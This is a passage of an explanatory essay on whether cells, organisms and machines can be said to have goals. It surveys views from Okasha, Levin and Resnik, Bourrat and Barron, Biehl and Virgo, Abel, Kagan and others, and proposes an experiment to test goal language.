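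Sonia Sultan, a biologist whose work DiFrisco and Gawne criticise, told Quanta Magazine that they had misunderstood it. She says that biological agency is a physical outcome of natural processes, involves no conscious desire and can be tested. In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Ball agrees that it would take very good evidence to show that neither mechanisms nor natural selection could explain agency, but he thinks DiFrisco and Gawne are aiming at "a broad target".

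### Treating a cactus as an agent

Okasha distinguishes being an agent from merely behaving like one. He told Quanta Magazine that "agency" is often just a fancy word for the ability to respond differently in different circumstances, but he also thinks it can help biologists to treat organisms as if they were agents. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes an example from his 2018 book, in which a cactus is treated as an agent that wants to survive and its spines as its strategy against animals that would eat it. This helps explain why cacti have spines without requiring anyone to believe that a cactus wants anything.

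Gardner (2019), reviewing the same book, suggests why this works. People are much better at solving some logical problems when the problems are about agents with goals. For example, many people struggle to work out which cards to turn over to test a rule about letters and numbers, but easily see whom to check in a bar to enforce a minimum drinking age. Biologists who imagine organisms as agents may therefore notice effects they would miss if they thought only about gene frequencies. This is a good reason to use the language, but it is a fact about human minds, so it doesn't show that the cactus has a goal.

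### Levin's test of usefulness

Michael Levin, a biologist who studies how cells build and repair bodies, applies goal language much more widely. In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) count cells, organisms, social groups, robots, computer programs and thermostats as agents. On their view, goals come in degrees, and a system has one whenever the tools of cybernetics or behavioural science work well for predicting and controlling it. Each claim about a goal needs support from experiments, so nobody can decide in advance whether a system has one.

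One of their signs of success is getting a large result from a small intervention. They mention experiments in which a simple trigger caused cells to build an eye, and others in which an animal's leg regrew over a year and a half after a 24-hour treatment. In their view, the cells did the detailed work themselves, so the experimenters didn't have to direct each one. They add that researchers discovered these abilities by treating cells as problem-solvers, and that knowing the molecules involved hadn't been enough.

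The history of a discovery doesn't show that nobody could have made it another way. A small trigger can also have a large effect in a system without a goal. Pushing one domino can knock down thousands, and pressing a button starts a washing machine's whole programme. Better evidence of a goal would be that the cells still built a working eye after someone blocked the usual way, since a row of dominoes stops at a gap.

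DiFrisco and Gawne also object to a scale. Birds evolved flight gradually, they argue, but it doesn't help to say that their wingless ancestors could fly a little. Levin and Resnik can reply that their scale measures which tools work on a system today, not how far it has evolved toward a human mind. If so, a low position on the scale indicates which experiments to try, and need not mean that the system has a small amount of what humans have.

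Levin and Resnik accept that detecting agency is fallible and depends on the observer. An observer with only the tools of physics may miss a goal that a more skilled observer could use to control the system. Similarly, a trained taster notices more in a blind wine test than a beginner does, although the wine is the same.

### Seeing goals in moving shapes

Observers can also see goals that aren't there. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a short animated film in which two triangles, one large and one small, and a disc moved around and through a rectangle with a section that opened like a door. They showed it to 34 students and asked them to write down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in terms of geometry. The other 33 described the shapes as living things, usually people, who might chase, fight or hide from each other.

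Heider and Simmel asked a second group, of 36 students, to interpret the shapes as people and answer questions about them. A third group, of 44, watched the film played backwards. But no group watched the same shapes moving at random, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the impression came from the way the shapes responded to each other.

DiFrisco and Gawne use the film as evidence that people attribute goals too readily. They also cite a 2020 study in which people judged whether, for example, the Earth has an ozone layer in order to protect it from ultraviolet light. Some people who rejected such statements when they had time to think accepted them when they had less than 3.2 seconds to answer.

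These results are a good reason not to trust first impressions of a droplet in a maze, but they don't show that goals exist only in the observer's mind. Similarly, the fact that people see faces in clouds doesn't show that all faces are imagined. Somebody had also animated the triangles to move as they did, so the students were wrong only if they thought the purpose behind the movements belonged to the triangles themselves.

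### Two questions about goal language

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, think much of the confusion comes from mixing up two questions. One is whether a biological system is a candidate for having goals. The other is whether describing it in terms of goals is useful.

One test of whether something is a candidate for having goals is to imagine moving it elsewhere in its normal environment. If it can still maintain itself and reproduce, it is a candidate. If it has to occupy a particular position in a larger system, any goal probably belongs to that system.

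| What we move | What happens | Candidate? |
|---|---|---|
| A human gene, within the cell nucleus | The cell generally doesn't copy it unless it joins the DNA in a suitable place | No |
| A human chromosome, within the nucleus | The cell can copy it | In a limited sense |
| A retrotransposon (a stretch of DNA that can spread through the genome) that encodes its own copying proteins | It can make more copies of itself | Yes |
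| A heart, within the body | It fails unless someone reconnects it | No |
| A free-living cell, within its water | It survives and divides | Yes |
| A honeybee colony, within its surroundings | It carries on, as beekeepers know | Yes |

Whether a system is a candidate for goal-directedness can depend on what else is nearby. Some retrotransposons lack the genes for their own copying proteins, so they are candidates only if other retrotransposons supply those proteins. Bourrat and Barron admit that choosing the "normal" environment is partly arbitrary. They also leave open whether a candidate really has goals, because answering that would require settling what it takes to represent a goal.

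The test would count too many things as goal-directed if we applied it to everything. If someone moved part of a forest fire to another dry part of the forest, it would keep burning and spread. Bourrat and Barron avoid this by restricting the test to biological systems, but they then assume a difference between fires and organisms instead of explaining it.

Goal language can be useful even when the thing described isn't a candidate for agency. A full account of how a heart works would have to cover fluids, muscles and nerves, but "the heart is for pumping blood" is often enough. Biologists also treat a gene as if it were trying to copy itself as many times as possible, although a gene on its own fails the test.

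The same shorthand can mislead. Biologists once thought that a worker bee's role was to serve the queen, and so they missed the fact that workers collectively control her. Bourrat and Barron therefore recommend using goals to suggest hypotheses, then looking for the mechanism. Both Mitchell and DiFrisco could follow this sensible advice without changing their minds about whether a cell really has goals.

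### Reading a machine's states as beliefs

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo try to define exactly when an observer may describe a machine as having beliefs and a goal. They assume that the observer knows how the machine works inside. The observer then proposes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem with hidden facts. The POMDP specifies how the hidden facts change, what the machine can sense and which results earn a reward.

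Next, the observer assigns a belief to each internal state *m*, written ψ(*m*), which gives a probability to each possible hidden fact. The interpretation is consistent if it meets two conditions:

- When an input moves the machine from one state to another, the belief assigned to the new state is what Bayes' rule would give, starting from the old belief.
- In each state, the machine's output is the best action for the goal, given the belief assigned to that state.

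Suppose a toy mouse has a counter that starts at zero. The mouse sniffs repeatedly for cheese, adding one when the smell seems to come from the right and subtracting one when it seems to come from the left. It goes right if the counter reaches +2 and left if the counter reaches −2. Here are three ways to interpret this system.

| What the observer assumes about the nose | Belief at +1 | Belief at +2 | Goal |
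|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | 80% that the cheese is on the right | 94% on the right | Get the cheese |
| Right 90% of the time | 90% on the right | 99% on the right | Get the cheese |
| Wrong 80% of the time | 80% on the left | 94% on the left | Avoid the cheese |

In the top row, each sniff from the right multiplies the odds that the cheese is on the right by 0.8/0.2, or 4. The odds are 4 to 1 at +1 and 16 to 1 at +2, and a sniff from the left lowers both the odds and the counter. If each sniff reduces utility by a twentieth of what success adds, waiting for a lead of two is also the best policy in all three rows. So all three interpretations are consistent, although they differ on what the mouse believes and even on what it wants.

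Consistency rules out some interpretations. Suppose another toy mouse remembers only its latest sniff. If the cheese stays put and the mouse's nose is right 80% of the time, smelling cheese on the right and then on the left should leave the odds even. This mouse can't represent even odds, because it has forgotten the first sniff. But the observer can make the interpretation consistent by supposing the mouse believes that someone moves the cheese at random before every sniff, so that only the latest sniff matters.

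Biehl and Virgo require the beliefs an observer attributes to a machine to be consistent with each other, not correct, so their test doesn't depend on the machine's real surroundings. An observer can even interpret a machine with no outputs as believing that it influences the world. They define an agent as a machine together with an interpretation, so the observer's choice of interpretation is part of the definition. Their definition also requires exact use of Bayes' rule, so it excludes animals that reason only approximately. They don't claim that all agents must fit this definition.

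Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to control in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. The cyberneticians Conant and Ashby had claimed that nothing can regulate a system well unless it is itself a model of that system, but researchers have since built many machines that do a job without any obvious model. Virgo and colleagues prove that whenever a system succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. They account for the machines that seem to have no model by pointing out that the observer imposes the model from outside and that it may be trivial.

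McGregor and colleagues show that goals and beliefs are hard to separate by looking only at outward behaviour. Suppose a mouse wants to get cheese at least once, and there is a 90% chance that it already has, but it can't tell. Its next move matters only if it hasn't succeeded yet, so it should act on that assumption. An observer might conclude that the mouse believed it had failed, although success was nine times as likely.

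These proofs establish when an interpretation is possible, but they don't show that the system has the beliefs in question. As McGregor and colleagues mention, a person may believe that a jar holds seven biscuits and yet not believe that squaring their number gives 49. Both beliefs describe the same state of the jar, so the method can't distinguish them, but a person working something out may take longer or make different mistakes depending on which belief they hold.

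### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

Abel and colleagues go further and argue that any measurement of agency depends on a reference frame, a set of choices the observer makes before measuring. They start from four conditions for agency, based largely on those of Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that each requires such a choice.

The observer first has to decide where the system ends. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on how they use it. The observer then has to ask whether the system is the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings seems to be, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball clearly isn't. Formal tests for this, such as the one in "Discovering Agents", still depend on which variables the observer includes.

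The observer also needs a principle for separating real goals from contrived ones, and must decide which changes in behaviour count as adapting. A thermostat adapts in the sense that its output changes with the temperature, but not in the sense of changing how it responds to a given temperature.

This is a philosophical argument, and Abel and colleagues say that a formal definition of a frame and a proof are still to come. It shows that "is this an agent?" is often an incomplete question. The claim that the choices are arbitrary is less convincing. The speed of a train depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, but once we have chosen, the answer isn't up to us. Some choices also have better reasons than others. A cell's membrane is a natural place to draw its boundary because the cell makes the membrane, whereas a person's body doesn't produce the stick they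 use.

Abel and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. They suggest that one could compare frames by how well they predict or explain, which would bring their view close to Dennett's.

### A condition inside the system

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that frame dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective. They also distrust outward behaviour, because the best poker player can still lose to bad luck. They propose sorting systems into three classes by how they process information.

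| Class | How the system turns input *I* into output *R* (ignoring noise) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | *R* = α*I*, where α doesn't depend on the input | Simple reflex |
| II | *R* = T[*I*], where T is a fixed rule that can include memory | Memristor, an electronic component whose resistance depends on past voltages |
| III | *R* = T[*I*], but each output can change T for next time | Memristor that also adjusts its own sensitivity |

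They think that only Class III systems can be agents, but that not all of them are. To show how the classes differ, they simulated a device from each and plotted its output against a steadily repeating input. The Class I device followed two fixed lines. The ordinary memristor traced the same loop repeatedly, forming a loop because its output also depended on earlier inputs. The adjustable memristor's loop gradually shifted and changed shape, which indicated that its response was changing.

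The classes are harder to apply than they look in the plots. Kagan and colleagues put "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I but "Bang Bang thermostats", which also switch on and off, in Class II. The thermostat in their simulation followed a timer rather than responding to its input, so it left out the feedback that makes a real thermostat interesting.

The line between Class II and Class III also depends on the observer's choices. The adjustable memristor's sensitivity changes, but the equations governing that change are fixed. If we count the sensitivity as part of the device's memory, the device follows one fixed rule and belongs in Class II. Kagan and colleagues could answer that engineers have good reasons to separate a fast response from a slow adjustment. That is reasonable, but it justifies preferring one frame, and the classification still depends on that choice.

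Even if we accept their classification, an electronic component can meet the condition. The condition may still be useful for ruling systems out.

### What evidence could divide the positions?

A good mechanistic model of an organism should predict everything that a description of its goals predicts. McGregor and colleagues regard the two descriptions as different explanations of the same behaviour, not as competing hypotheses. A fair comparison therefore has to account for how much information each description needs.

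Suppose a mouse always takes the shortest route to one square in a grid of 100 squares with walls. An observer could list which of four directions it takes from each square, at 2 bits per square, for a total of 200 bits. Naming the square it is heading for takes only about 7 bits, but the observer also needs a program that finds shortest routes. If that program takes 300 bits, the goal description takes 307, so the list is shorter. But for ten mice heading for different squares, ten lists need 2,000 bits, while one program and ten goals need 370.

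The better description of one mouse therefore depends partly on what else the observer wants to describe. An observer who already has the program can predict the mouse's move from every square by adding a 7-bit goal. Seven bits of the list would cover only three squares.

Researchers could run a similar contest on cells. One team would describe a developing organ by the final shape it develops toward, and another by the signals that pass between its cells. Both would have the same data and the same limit on model length. They would then predict the result of an intervention neither had seen, such as moving part of the organ to the wrong place. If the goal-based model repeatedly predicted better, DiFrisco and Gawne would have the kind of result they ask for. If it did no better, Levin and Resnik would have to stop using goal language for that system, because they accept that its use depends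 on experimental success.

Such a contest could show that goal language is useful without showing that goals are real. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda sets two requirements for a scientific account of agency: it must find a place for agency among causes and show that explanations need it. An experiment could help with the first. Suppose researchers altered a small part of a mouse's brain, and the mouse then headed for a different square, found new routes to it and got around unfamiliar walls. They would have good evidence that this part helped to store the goal, and that an observer hadn't just read the goal into the mouse's movements.

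The second requirement is harder to meet, because a complete account of the mouse's neurons would predict the same detours, though it would be much longer. A realist can say that such an account would describe the goal in other words, just as an account of every molecule in a room would include the room's temperature. DiFrisco, who told Quanta Magazine that agency is a psychological concept, would probably also want evidence about the mouse's mental states, but mice and bacteria, unlike people, can't report theirs.
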